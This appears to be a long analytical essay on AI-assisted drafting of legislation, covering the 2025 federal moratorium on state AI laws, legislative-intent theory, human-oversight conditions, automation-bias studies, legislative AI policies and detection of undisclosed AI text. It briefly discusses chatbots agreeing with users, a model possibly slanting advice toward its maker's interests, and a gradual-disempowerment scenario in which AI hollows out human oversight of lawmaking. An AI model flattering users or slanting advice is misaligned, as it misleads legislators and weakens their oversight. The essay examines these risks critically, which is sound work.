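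Many people in the House knew about the moratorium. During the committee's 26-hour markup that week, the senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, proposed removing it and lost 24 to 29. Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025) reports that the chairman, Brett Guthrie, said the language came from Representative Jay Obernolte and members of the House's AI task force. The National Conference of State Legislatures had already written to the committee to object. By May 16 the clause was national news, and Fortune (2025) carried a report that it had outraged state governments.

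Nobody has publicly identified the person who should have told Greene. She was not on the committee, so she depended on her aides, her party's leaders and colleagues who sat on it. Her aides could have learned about the clause from the news. Leaders who wanted the bill to pass had little reason to point out a clause that might lose votes. The wording was also easy to overlook because the committee had attached it to an upgrade of the Commerce Department's computer systems, according to R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*.

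Voting by cues probably made Greene's surprise more likely. Democrats had objected loudly, but Republicans don't normally treat Democratic opposition to a Republican budget as a warning. "I thought I was voting on taxes, energy, and border security," Greene told a hearing in June, MeriTalk reported. She could safely follow her party on those subjects, but she disagreed with it on a minor provision and needed someone who knew her views well enough to notice the conflict.

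A member of Congress has a motive to plead ignorance once a vote becomes unpopular, and nobody outside Greene's office can check her account. But the admission was embarrassing. The Washington Examiner reported that Eric Swalwell, a California Democrat, told her that reading the bill was her one job.

Another House Republican had a similar experience with a clause that would have prevented federal courts from using their contempt power to enforce certain orders unless the people suing had put up money as security. Courts seldom demand such security in constitutional cases, as Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Measure Targeting Judges Unlikely to Clear Senate* explains, so the clause would have made many orders against the Trump administration hard to enforce. When the first questioner at a town hall in Nebraska asked Representative Mike Flood about it, he replied, "This provision was unknown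 to me when I voted for that bill," according to 3 News Now. The constituent who asked could explain what the clause did and why it didn't belong in a budget bill.

Neither clause became law, but different people stopped them. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan expert on the staff, ruled against the contempt clause under the Byrd Rule, but only because it had too little to do with the budget. The House had let the clause through, and The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian rejects GOP’s attempt to limit courts’ contempt powers* reports that it had received little notice on the floor. The parliamentarian would have had no grounds to object to an equally harmful clause about spending.

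It took politicians to stop the moratorium. PolitiFact describes how senators tied it to federal broadband funding, which gave it a closer connection to the budget. It stayed in the bill until July 1, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) credits the removal to a small Republican rebellion and united Democratic opposition. One of the rebels, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, had objected as early as May because she wanted to keep her state's protections until Congress passed its own.

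There were 40 days for this later check, and the Senate had not yet voted. If the Senate had voted first and the House last, Greene and Flood might have found out about the clauses only after they became law.

More accurate drafting would not have helped either of them, because nobody complained that the clauses failed to do what their sponsors wanted. If someone in Greene's office had given a chatbot the bill and asked what in it took power away from the states, it would very likely have found the moratorium in minutes. An aide who followed the news could also have found it, but an office can write the question once and have a model answer it for every bill.

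### Legislatures that borrow their text

Congress at least had experts who knew about the clauses. Many state legislators have long relied on people outside the legislature to write their bills. Sanders and Schneier describe research that compared bills introduced across the states to identify those that reused text from another state or from a lobby group's model bill. It found that the legislatures with the fewest resources borrowed the most.

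Borrowing can be sensible. After ten years of use in another state, a law has been through that state's courts and agencies, and someone there can say what went wrong with it. Vermont legislator Monique Priestley borrowed in this way when she modeled a bill on a California law. The amount of shared text can't show whether the borrowers understood it.

A lobby group's model bill is more worrying because the person who understands it is a lobbyist. The lobbyist may know the subject better than any legislative aide and can answer detailed questions about the bill, but is unlikely to warn a legislator that a provision mostly benefits the lobbyist's client. A legislature that works this way already lacked the independent expert whom AI is supposed to displace.

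### What AI could add

The simplest benefit of AI for a part-time legislator without staff is a second opinion on what a lobbyist says. She could give a model the lobbyist's draft and the existing law, then ask who gains, what other states do and what an opponent would say, all during the hearing, while the lobbyist was still there to answer. Legislators and lobbyists already use AI to transcribe hearings posted on YouTube, so they can follow hundreds of bills across several committees. Priestley told McQue that this "does allow you to be in more places at one time."

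Better-staffed members could benefit too. While working on a housing bill that passed in 2026, Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying single-family homes. AI might also correct the errors that the 2016 survey found. Hertel-Fernandez told Columbia Magazine that estimating opinion in a single district was too slow and expensive for offices to do regularly, and that lobbyists supplied their own figures instead. A current model could probably do much of that analysis from public survey data in an afternoon.

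Sanders and Schneier expect AI to have a larger effect on the balance between legislatures and the executive. A party that controls Congress but not the White House would rather settle details in the statute than leave them to an agency. They cite research finding that, from 1993 to 2014, significant laws passed under divided government were 65% more complex than similar ones passed under unified government. Writing such detail takes expertise on many subjects, and agencies have far more of it than Congress. A model that can draft as readily about crop-harvesting machines as about street lighting would reduce that advantage. Sanders and Schneier compare adding one AI tool to adding several people to an office, but at a much lower cost.

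This argument is strong when a lack of expertise keeps a law vague, but often the cause is something else. Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that Congress has powerful political incentives to be vague and let someone else make the hard decisions, and a better drafting tool doesn't remove those incentives. The executive can also use AI to find room for its own preferences in even a detailed statute.

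Detail in a law gives Congress control only if someone in Congress chose it. If a model drafts forty specific rules for a farm bill and the sponsor approves them without much thought, the rules reduce the agency's discretion without giving the sponsor more control.

### Interests behind the model

Congress regulates the companies that make chatbots, and those companies have their own interests. The comparison with lobbyists leaves this out because it treats a model as having no client. According to Fortune, the AI industry had lobbied for light, uniform rules before the moratorium appeared. A legislator who asked a chatbot for advice on the moratorium would have been consulting a product whose maker might gain or lose from it.

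Priestley told McQue that she wonders whether a model will admit its own weaknesses when she asks about the harms AI could do to children or businesses. When she asked, the model gave her evidence that AI was risky, which surprised her. That is somewhat reassuring, but one legislator's questions can't rule out a subtler slant, such as a tendency to suggest weaker penalties.

An AI company probably has little stake in most legislation. It has no obvious reason to care how Vermont licenses dentists, whereas the dentists' lobbyist cares a great deal. On AI, copyright, data centers or electricity prices, the company may have a larger stake than the lobbyist. A lobbyist's bias is also easier to allow for, because the legislator knows who pays the lobbyist and can invite someone from the other side. If a widely used model were biased, the same bias would affect every legislature that used it, and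 few members would know to allow for it.

The person using the chatbot can also introduce bias. Priestley points out that legislators are often trying to build a case for something they already want to pass, and that chatbots tend to agree with their users. A lobbyist on the other side would at least contradict the legislator. A current model would give her a good case against her bill if she asked for one, but she would have to want to hear it.

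Sanders and Schneier accept that technology companies or legislators could manipulate AI-written law, but they argue that the risks are "not dramatically different from what we endure today," since lobbyists already steer policy for their clients. That is a fair defense of AI in a legislature that depends on lobbyists, but a weaker one where the alternative is a House lawyer who can't also work for a lobbyist.

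### Where there is most to lose

Congress has the most to lose because it still employs so many people who know what is in a bill and have no stake in it. Cross and Gluck count more than 4,000 nonpartisan, long-serving experts who write laws, check them and advise on them. The parliamentarian who ruled out the contempt clause is one of them. It would be a mistake to let this group shrink because a model can produce similar text.

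Committee staff are a more mixed case. House Republicans cut 600 committee staff jobs in 1995, about a third of the total. Brookings' *The New Congressional Staff* reports complaints from lobbyists, citizens' groups and people who work in Congress that very few members or staff now have real expertise in the subjects they handle. A committee that still has a specialist in rural hospitals, for example, would lose a lot by replacing that person with a model, but a committee that has had no specialist for years could gain from a good one, as long as it still tried to hire a specialist.

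Members' personal offices probably have less legal expertise to lose than either. A model would explain most bills better than a new aide could. The office would still need someone who knows the member well enough to recognize a clause the member would object to, though the moratorium shows that having staff doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

Legislators in South Dakota or Vermont have no staff of their own, so they risk little by using AI for work they would otherwise do alone or leave to a lobbyist. Their legislatures risk more if AI-written text starts to bypass the central drafting office, because the lawyers there may be the only disinterested experts who read a bill before it passes.

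## When a vote on unread text is only a formality

A bill that no expert has read still becomes law if enough members vote for it. Whether such a vote is only a formality is partly a legal question about how members can enact text whose contents they don't know, and partly a practical question about whether they could have stopped a clause they would have opposed.

### How members can mean a law they have not read

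Lawyers often speak of what the legislature intended, as though it had a single mind. The lecture *In Defence of Legislative Intention* (Lincoln's Inn, 2020) sets out the usual objections. Members vote for the same bill with different intentions, and courts don't try to discover what each one intended. Australia's High Court has called legislative intention a fiction that serves no useful purpose. Sceptics can add that most legislators often haven't read the law they are voting on, as *The Normative Construction of Legislative Intent* notes.

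The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a member who votes for a bill need only intend its text to become law, with whatever meaning the country's legal culture gives to such texts. She doesn't need to know what that meaning is. If the bill offers grants to "the 50 States," she has voted to leave out Washington DC, even if she never saw that wording and would have objected to it.

Matczak (2017), in *Three Kinds of Intention in Lawmaking*, explains why a vote on unread text might be enough to make it law. A ministry employee can choose the words of a law, but giving them legal force is a separate act that only the legislature can perform. Matczak compares the legislature to a customer who shows a hairdresser a photograph of a celebrity and asks to look like that. The customer gives the order, although somebody else made the picture.

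Matczak's main evidence is that many members of parliament follow their party leaders when voting on bills they don't know, and the resulting laws are still valid. He concludes that a member's understanding of a bill is only a motive for the vote, like party loyalty, and isn't part of what makes the vote count. He argues that if a parliament enacted the Ten Commandments, judges should read them as people have historically understood them, whatever the members thought the commandments meant.

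If Raz and Matczak are right, AI drafting doesn't weaken the legal force of a vote, since members already enact words that other people chose. The legal philosopher Richard Ekins objects that this kind of theory portrays members as blindly accepting any text put in front of them, and his objection matters more once AI chooses the words. Matczak replies that voting for a text can be rational in the same way as appointing a judge. Legislators don't control what the judge will decide, but they can assess whether the candidate is suitable. That reply works only if somebody has assessed the bill, or if members have good grounds to trust whatever produced it. Otherwise the vote is valid, but the members had little reason to cast it.

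A more generous view is that members who haven't read a bill adopt the understanding of people they trust. *Good Intentions*, an article on committee reports, opens with a line from Justice John Paul Stevens of the US Supreme Court: "Legislators, like other busy people, often depend on the judgment of trusted colleagues." The Court routinely consulted such reports for evidence of what members had in mind until it began to question the practice in the mid-1980s. Cross (2019), in *The Staffer's Error Doctrine*, describes a new type of legislator who manages a staff that produces statutes instead of drafting them personally. According to a review in Jotwell, Cross calls this the "staffer delegation model."

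On this view, the law does lose something if nobody understood the bill, because the members had no understanding to adopt. The loss may be smaller than it sounds, since a member who reads an accurate AI summary and votes because of it has meant at least what the summary contained, without an intermediary. But a two-page summary of a 1,000-page bill leaves out most of the text, and when staff wrote the bill, somebody had usually meant that part too.

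Rabanos and Spaić go further than Raz. They accept that a chatbot has no intentions and argue that law doesn't need an author with intentions. They apply this to the Porto Alegre ordinance. Ramiro Rosário intended to make a law and to change something in the city when he typed his prompt, but on their account nobody intended the particular words ChatGPT generated. (One could reply that he adopted those words by proposing them.) If law required an intention behind its words, the ordinance might not count as law, even though the council passed it. Rabanos and Spaić find this hard to accept, so they give up the requirement.

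They rely instead on what people do with a text. They cite Karl Olivecrona, who held that people treat a rule as binding because it has gone through certain formalities and is labeled "law," whoever wrote it. They also cite Francesca Poggi, who argues that legislators share an intention to follow a procedure and accept the result as law, but share no intention about what the result means. Judges and other readers then settle the meaning.

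Rabanos and Spaić end with a story about a tribe that finds a book of rules in the forest. Its members read the book, hold a meeting and decide to live by it. The chieftain settles disputes with it and children learn from it. Then someone discovers a thousand cats jumping on typewriters, and a person who copies down whatever sounds sensible and binds it into books. The discoverer runs home shouting, "Law is dead. We have no law." On Rabanos and Spaić's theory, the discoverer is wrong, because the tribe made the book into law by using it.

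The story is persuasive, but the tribe read the book before adopting it, just as Matczak's customer looked at the photograph. At most, the two examples show that a text could be law even if none of the people adopting it had looked at it, not that adopting it would be sensible.

These theories would guide a judge differently. Suppose a bill offers grants to "each state" without defining the term, and Washington DC sues for a share. A judge who follows Raz asks what "state" conventionally means in such a statute. A judge who thinks members adopted their colleagues' understanding looks for what the committee's staff meant, perhaps in the report they wrote. If a model wrote both the bill and the report, that judge will find a description of the text but no evidence of what anybody meant by it. Rabanos and Spaić would expect the judge to choose a meaning and give reasons. A judge can decide the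 case under all three theories, but if nobody in the legislature had a view on whether DC counts, the judge is in effect the first to make that choice.

Collins and Tan attribute intention to the legislature itself, treating it as an agent whose point of view depends on its procedures and structures rather than on what individual members intended. An AI-written bill could express that point of view if the procedures still worked. Whether they would is a practical question that can't be settled by a theory of legislative intention.

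### What real oversight requires

A law can be valid even though the people who passed it had no real chance of stopping it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give four conditions under which a person who supervises an AI system can prevent harm. They were thinking of systems that diagnose patients or rank job applicants, but the conditions also apply to a legislator if "harm" means a provision she would have rejected had she known about it.

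She needs the power to change the outcome, which they call causal power. A stop button that doesn't work gives a supervisor only a "pseudo-option." But an unattractive option is still a real one, so a member who can only vote yes or no on a huge bill has real power, even if voting no means losing a tax cut she wanted. Marjorie Taylor Greene had a lot of this power in May 2025, when the House passed the budget bill by one vote.

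Greene lacked the relevant knowledge, or epistemic access. A supervisor has to know what could go wrong and what would prevent it, though not everything about the system. Reading the bill is the obvious way to get this knowledge, and *Don't Be Silly* describes Hanah Volokh's proposal that members abstain or vote no unless they have read a bill in full. But a Cato Institute commentary points out that only an expert will recognize the important details in the text. Most members would not see the significance of where a new tax credit is placed, for example.

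Self-control means being able to make a decision and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people can lack it when they are too tired to think, or when their work is so dull that their attention wanders. A member at the end of an all-night session might lack self-control in this sense, and so might an aide checking the fortieth AI draft of the week.

Finally, a supervisor needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to prevent the harm. A person with two roles may be torn between them. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to pick the best job candidates while correcting unfairness in the software that ranks them. A committee chair who sponsors a bill and oversees its review has a similar conflict.

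On their account, a person with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, and effective oversight also requires fitting intentions. Voters can reasonably blame a member who didn't know about a clause for failing to arrange for someone to tell her, even though this account seems to excuse her. The link between knowledge and responsibility may also affect how people behave. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker connection between their own actions and a drone crash. A member who approves whatever she is given may likewise come to feel that the result has little to do with her.

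With or without AI, most members would fail the knowledge condition for most of a large bill, so their individual oversight was already close to nominal. A legislature can do better as a team, because members have the power and their staff have the knowledge. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility, but their definition covers individuals and leaves group responsibility aside. A team passes only if the knowledge reaches someone with the power to use it while there is still time. In 2004 Steve Bailey told Senator Conrad about the tax-return clause on the day he found it. In 2025 plenty of people in the House knew about the moratorium on state AI laws, but Greene said she did not know about it when she voted.

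Much of the disagreement about AI comes from whether people judge the member alone or her whole team. AI changes little about the member, who didn't know the text before either, but it may remove the people on her team who did.

### Five ways to produce a bill

The table applies the four conditions to five ways of producing a bill, assuming in each case that most members vote without reading it. An omnibus bill combines many subjects. The entries are judgments about a typical case, and a particular bill could do much better or worse.

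| How the bill is produced | Power to change it | Knowledge of the text | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff write an omnibus bill | Leaders can change it, while most members can only vote yes or no | Spread among staff, whom members can ask | Poor if the text arrives hours before the vote | Mixed, since leaders' staff want it to pass and the minority's staff look for faults |
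| A lobbyist writes it and legislative counsel check it | The sponsor can revise or drop it | The lobbyist knows its purpose, and counsel know its legal effect | Depends on counsel's workload | Good for the legal check, but the lobbyist may hide who benefits |
| AI writes a first draft and legislative counsel check it | The sponsor can revise or drop it | Counsel know its legal effect, but the aide may not have settled its purpose | Worse if repairs take up counsel's time | Good, since the aide and counsel both work for the sponsor |
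| AI writes it and the drafting office only formats it | The sponsor can revise or drop it | Only what the aide learned while prompting and reading | Depends on the aide's time and patience | The aide wants a usable bill, but nobody has the job of finding faults |
| AI writes it, reviews it and summarizes it | Members can still vote no, but may see no reason to | Possibly nobody's | Poor if people trust the review and stop reading | Members may mean well, but nobody has the job of finding faults |

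Members can vote no in all five rows, so a rule that only preserves their right to vote would treat every row the same. The rows differ most in who knows the text and whether that person has a reason to speak up.

The rows without AI are not always better. A lobbyist can explain a clause precisely but may leave out the part that matters most. An aide who used a chatbot may know less, but works for the member and can settle the policy when counsel ask about it. If counsel had checked both drafts, a member might reasonably prefer the aide's.

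The vote on a staff-written omnibus can also be only a formality when leaders rush it. The vote on a bill that AI has written, reviewed and summarized could be more than a formality if a determined member spent an hour asking a model who gained from each part of the bill. She would then know more than most of her colleagues usually do. But members have staff because they are short of time, so an arrangement that depends on unusual effort from members is fragile.

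In the bottom row, the draft, the review and the summary may also share a mistake if one model produced them all. Even without a mistake, the members would have nobody to ask about the three documents.

### One more ghostwriter

People who think AI only widens an old gap can point out that legislators have long voted for text written by others, including lobbyists, agency lawyers and interns. In this view, AI is another source of drafts.

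TaxProf Blog gives a gloomier account of continuity, in which AI may complete a long loss of skill. The post says this decline may have begun with the weakening of committee chairs in the 1970s, ideological polarization in the 1990s, or legislative strategies built on gridlock in the 2010s.

The post also describes how, around the Second World War, drafters moved from narrative tax legislation to small, targeted changes to existing law. The law professor George Yin describes such a bill as "just a series of snippets," which only someone trained in tax law could follow. But the experts who drafted the snippets also wrote accompanying committee reports, which members used to make decisions about the text. Members have therefore depended on explanations for some 80 years. AI could change whether those explanations come from someone who knows why the text was written as it was.

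Some of the evidence doesn't fit a steady decline. Shobe found that Congress historically lacked the resources to draft statutes well and had spent forty years building a more professional process. Cross dates the rise of the legislator as manager to roughly the same decades. If both are right, members gave up drafting while the staff who took it over were getting better at it. Congress would then lose more by replacing those staff today than it would have in 1970, so the fact that members have long left drafting to others is a weaker reason not to worry about AI drafting.

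If AI drafting is just another form of ghostwriting, AI-written bills should have the same sort of faults as lobbyists' drafts, cause the most trouble where staff are already scarce, and improve with the same remedies, such as more lawyers and more time. Most of the evidence so far fits this. The House lawyers' complaints about AI drafts resemble their older complaints about text from outside the office, and the known embarrassments have been minor. But these are early cases, in which people still handled the text at several points.

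The comparison with human ghostwriters is weakest when someone has to explain a clause. A human ghostwriter usually had some reason for each clause, and the member can ask what it was. If the continuity reading is right, offices will be able to explain AI-drafted clauses about as often as clauses that people drafted.

A legislature could test this by picking 200 clauses at random from recent bills and giving each sponsor's office a week to say who wanted the clause and what it was for. Suppose the offices could explain 80% of the clauses written by people. If they could also explain 75% of the AI-drafted ones, the continuity reading would look right. If they could explain only 30%, it would look doubtful. The comparison would have to match clauses of similar difficulty, since aides may give models the routine ones. Offices would also have to admit which clauses came from a model, and many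 now prefer not to.

### Institutions that keep their form

The opposing reading is that AI could leave every step of lawmaking in place while removing the human judgment that made those steps matter. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a general version of this argument about economies, cultures and governments. It argues that these systems serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because the systems can't run without them. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, fill its offices and serve in its army, so it has to keep enough of them willing. The paper compares future states in which AI does this work to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they need less from them.

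In a brief discussion of legislatures, Kulveit and colleagues write that "democratic processes might persist formally but become less meaningful." Politicians might still make the decisions but ask AI systems what legislation to pass, how to write it and what the existing law is. Citizens might find the law harder to understand or criticize. Anyone reviewing an AI system's decisions might need more AI to do it. Such a state could look better than today's on the surface, with more efficient services and less petty corruption.

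Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this, because those who keep people involved fall behind those who don't. It can happen without any model seeking power or any politician planning it. In a legislature, an aide with a chatbot could produce forty amendments in an afternoon, while an aide in another office discussed two with legislative counsel. If members get credit for what they file, the second office has a reason to copy the first. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to invest less in skills they think AI will soon take over, which makes AI more likely to take them over. A legislature would be doing this if it stopped training drafters because it expected better models.

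The argument is a forecast about whole societies and includes no measurements from a legislature. Parts of it also fit legislatures poorly. A company that refuses to automate may lose customers to a rival, but Congress has no rival that could take over passing federal laws, so it can limit amendments or hire more lawyers without being replaced. Its members and parties do face pressure to automate because they compete with one another, but they also write the rules they compete under.

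The argument may also overstate the value of human participation. Kulveit and colleagues think people inside an institution help keep it close to what people want. But many of the senior congressional aides surveyed in 2016 misjudged their constituents' opinions by 40 points or more. A member who replaced such an aide would lose a colleague who can answer questions, but not a reliable guide to what constituents think.

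If this reading is right, lawmaking should still look healthy. Committees would hold as many hearings and publish as many reports as before, perhaps more, and the drafts might contain fewer mistakes. But fewer people would be able to explain a pending bill, and members would change fewer of the drafts that reached them.

The theory that the legislative process has become hollow is hard to test by observation, because a hollow process would still look fine. One test is to count how often an AI draft changes in substance before the vote, and to ask the people who left a draft unchanged what it does. If they can explain it, they probably left it alone because it was good. A bolder test would be to switch off the models for a week and ask staff to explain the bills on the calendar. If they did as well as staff did before AI, that would count heavily against the theory. So would evidence that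 members were using AI to question and reject more clauses. Monique Priestley's search for a law that Vermont could copy is a small example of a legislator using AI to take a larger part in writing a bill.

Both readings can also be true at different times. AI might begin as another ghostwriter whose drafts experts check, then lose that check as the experts retire and nobody replaces them. No single decision would mark the change, so a legislature that wanted to notice it would have to start measuring while it still had people who could explain its bills.

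### If the drafts were flawless

Better models would settle some of this dispute, but how much depends on what "flawless" means. It might mean only that a draft has no legal errors, or that it follows the aide's instructions exactly. Either kind of draft could still include choices that nobody knew they were making, as with the $1,000 for heating bills. The most demanding standard is that a draft contains what the member would have chosen after hearing all the consequences.

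Someone who sees AI as a ghostwriter could welcome all three. Drafts without legal errors would save the House lawyers many hours. If a draft also contained everything the member would have chosen, this person might say the member loses nothing by not reading it.

One reply is that reliable software makes people stop checking. Sterz and colleagues explain that automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's output instead of looking for information oneself, is most likely with systems that work well. Turning to other tasks is rational when a system rarely fails, and a long run without bad results can produce what psychologists call "learned carelessness." After ten years of perfect drafts, a member might have nobody left who could notice that an update had made the model worse. She could still vote against a bill, but she would not know when she should. Her oversight would then be nominal,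 even if every bill so far had been good.

This worry is about future errors, so it would disappear if the drafts could never go wrong. Members would still want different things, though. The 2025 moratorium did what its sponsors intended, and Greene would have voted against it. No draft can be what all 435 members of the House would have chosen, so even a bill that does exactly what its sponsor wants needs readers who work for the other members.

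Suppose every member had an AI adviser, also flawless, that compared each bill with her views and told her how to vote. Most members would get better advice than they have ever had.

But on many subjects a member has no settled view for the adviser to consult. Like the staff in Ward Hussey's drafting room, she may change her mind once she hears the consequences. If the adviser explained the choice and asked her, she would learn enough to defend her vote. If it predicted her decision instead to save her time, she might cast the right vote on every bill and still be unable to tell a constituent why.

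## Rules meant to keep an informed person in the process

Legislatures have started to write rules on how members and staff may use AI. Most require a person to be involved at some point, but few require that person to understand the bill.

### A person must finish the text

The Committee on House Administration's *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024) introduced an AI policy for the whole House. Current House guidance lets staff use a chatbot to help write a bill but forbids them to use one to finalize legislation, according to a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. On paper, a staffer who breaks the rules could lose access to AI tools, lose their job, or face fines or prison.

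In practice, the House depends on staffers to report their own and their colleagues' violations, but most of the staffers the Post interviewed did not know the rules. A former senior Republican aide described his office's use of AI as "a free-for-all." People familiar with House operations knew of no enforcement by the chief administrative officer, whose staff run the chamber's technology.

The confusion about AI rules in Congress is partly deliberate. In *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026), Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, explains that the technology offices approve tools but let members decide how to use them. Some members have banned AI in their offices. The House has approved Claude and the Senate has not, so two aides working on the same bill may be under different rules.

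An office could satisfy the rule on finalizing legislation without anyone understanding the text. An aide might change one word of a chatbot's draft and send it on. If the draft then went through the "formatting only" track, the last person to handle it could be a paralegal checking its layout. The House's own principles are stricter. In a 2024 report, the Committee on House Administration said that significant decisions must rest with "human experts who can interpret AI outputs within the broader context." A new aide working on a long bill under a deadline is usually not an expert.

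A model policy for individual offices, the *Template Congressional Office Generative AI Use Policy*, bars AI from replacing human judgment on policy positions or votes. This rule covers the decisions an office knows it is making, but it would not help the aide from the heating example, who never noticed that a tax credit could be refundable.

The House policy has had some practical effect. The Committee on House Administration reported that the policy became part of internal deliberations before all major software purchases, and that the House would review it at least once a year. Individual offices can also enforce their own limits. One Republican press secretary caught her assistant breaking the office's policy and confronted the assistant. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office requires AI training, forbids using AI for final products such as floor speeches, and holds unannounced spot checks.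 A spot check could include asking the staffer to explain a clause, which would reveal more than just checking whether a chatbot wrote it.

### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

Other parts of government have used rules like these for longer than legislatures have. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies on software that helps officials make decisions, such as whom to release before trial. Some banned decisions made by software alone. Others required officials to use their own discretion or to be involved in a "meaningful" way.

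Green concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and they override good advice as well as bad. The policies can still do harm, because a promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a faulty system and to blame the reviewing official when it fails. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its reviewers can do the job before it adopts an algorithm. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve the plan.

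Later experiments support part of this. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. In the main test, the researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
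| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The beginners looked as capable as the experts when the suggestions were good. When the suggestions were bad, the experts did better, but even they got fewer than half right. An office that judged its aides by the quality of their finished drafts could likewise mistake inexperienced aides for experts.

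Reading a mammogram is unlike reading a statute, but a test with business documents had a similar result. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) gave consultants a case that required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. The researchers chose it because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of consultants working without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. Brief training in using the model did not help. A current model would probably solve that case, so the result is better evidence of how people treat a plausible answer than of how often they will get a bad one.

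Defenders of human review can point out that a House lawyer has more time than the people in these experiments, knows the subject, and can look up the statute. They can also cite *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments. On average, a person working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but the combination tended to do better when the person was the stronger of the two. This suggests that a human check is most useful where the checker is more reliable than the model. Soon nobody may be more reliable than the model on citations, but the people who were in the room are more reliable on what two senators agreed to leave vague.

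### Members must take responsibility

Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, spoke at an event on AI on November 4, 2026, after officials had noticed a sharp rise in AI-written amendments, some of which referred to laws that do not exist. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*, she told members that they remain responsible for every decision and that drafting an amendment with AI is no substitute for debating it with colleagues. She did not ask them to stop using AI, and Kitson (2026), in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*, reports her saying that it can help draft amendments.

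The Parliament's secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, described a case in which an AI tool gave a member wrong legal advice and the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove it wrong. One such answer a week would take up two-fifths of those lawyers' time. The member who asked the question would do almost none of that work, so accepting responsibility for the final vote gives them little reason to be careful earlier on.

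Officials are preparing guidelines that would ask everyone to be open about using AI, keep sensitive files out of public tools and check the output. Since 2024 the Parliament's unelected staff have had to disclose their use of AI, but its elected members don't have to for an amendment, a question or a speech. Binding the members may require a change to the Parliament's rules of procedure, which would have to go through its constitutional affairs committee.

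On November 12 the Parliament passed a resolution that AI should not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) gives the vote as 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions. Members can comply just by voting in person, which they already have to do. The resolution's defenders could reply that it still removes an excuse. After Metsola's warning, a member caught citing a law that doesn't exist can hardly say that nobody told them to check. But voters would have to impose the penalty, and they rarely hear about an amendment that fails in committee.

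### A proposed limit in California

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, wants to amend the state constitution to prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. A law made in violation of the amendment would be invalid. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reported that she planned to introduce the amendment on December 7, 2026. Two-thirds of each chamber would have to approve it before it went to the voters.

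Krell's proposal is narrower than a ban on AI drafting. It would let legislators use AI to research, compare and summarize laws, and its limit would apply only to California's legislature. She chose a constitutional amendment over an ordinary bill partly so that voters would have to discuss the question.

Krell did not explain how to tell whether AI had replaced human judgment in making a law. The law professor Ryan Calo told NPR that such a rule needs to specify precisely what can't be used, and by whom. Alexander Kolodin, a Republican state representative in Arizona, used ChatGPT to help draft part of a bill on political deepfakes in 2024. Under a rule like Krell's, a court would have to decide whether he had made the choices in that part himself.

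A breach could be hard to prove. Most of the evidence would be prompts and conversations inside legislators' offices, which the law often protects. Many American courts also accept an officially certified bill as properly passed and won't hear evidence about what happened beforehand. Krell's amendment could override that practice, but judges would then have to question how legislators reached their decisions. A sponsor, meanwhile, could meet the requirement by declaring that she had read the draft and agreed with it.

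Invalidating the law is also harsh on people who had no part in drafting it. If a court struck down a tenants' rights law five years after it passed, tenants would lose their protection because an aide had misused a chatbot. That risk would give legislators a strong reason to hide any use of AI, including uses the amendment allows.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that legislators who rely on AI too much might stop thinking problems through, but that AI could also reduce human errors and prejudices. The best argument for Krell's proposal may be that it addresses who decides, a question better software won't settle. When South Korea's president cited Google's Gemini in October to support a position on who should attend cabinet meetings, opposition politicians objected to using an AI answer to guide a government decision, regardless of its quality.

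### Labels and undisclosed use

Disclosure is a milder requirement. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international organization of national parliaments, advises its members to "label AI-assisted documents, specifying the tool and version used." The Union can't enforce this, and parliaments seem to have largely ignored it. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) looked for AI writing in thousands of documents from Britain and Sweden. They also searched them for the names of popular models and related terms, and found no disclosures.

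To build a detector, the researchers started with 1,400 texts in each language, written before 2022 and so almost certainly by people. They had a model summarize each text, then had a model write a new one from the summary alone, much as a politician might start from a few key points. They used Google's Gemini for both languages and also OpenAI's GPT-5 mini for English.

The detector gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighboring words, positive if the word or pair is typical of the AI texts and negative if it is typical of the human ones. It labels a passage as AI-written if the weights add up to zero or more. Anyone can inspect the weights, which matters to a person accused of using AI. The detector correctly labeled 95% of single paragraphs held back for testing in English and 97% in Swedish. It wrongly flagged about 6% of human paragraphs in English and 4% in Swedish.

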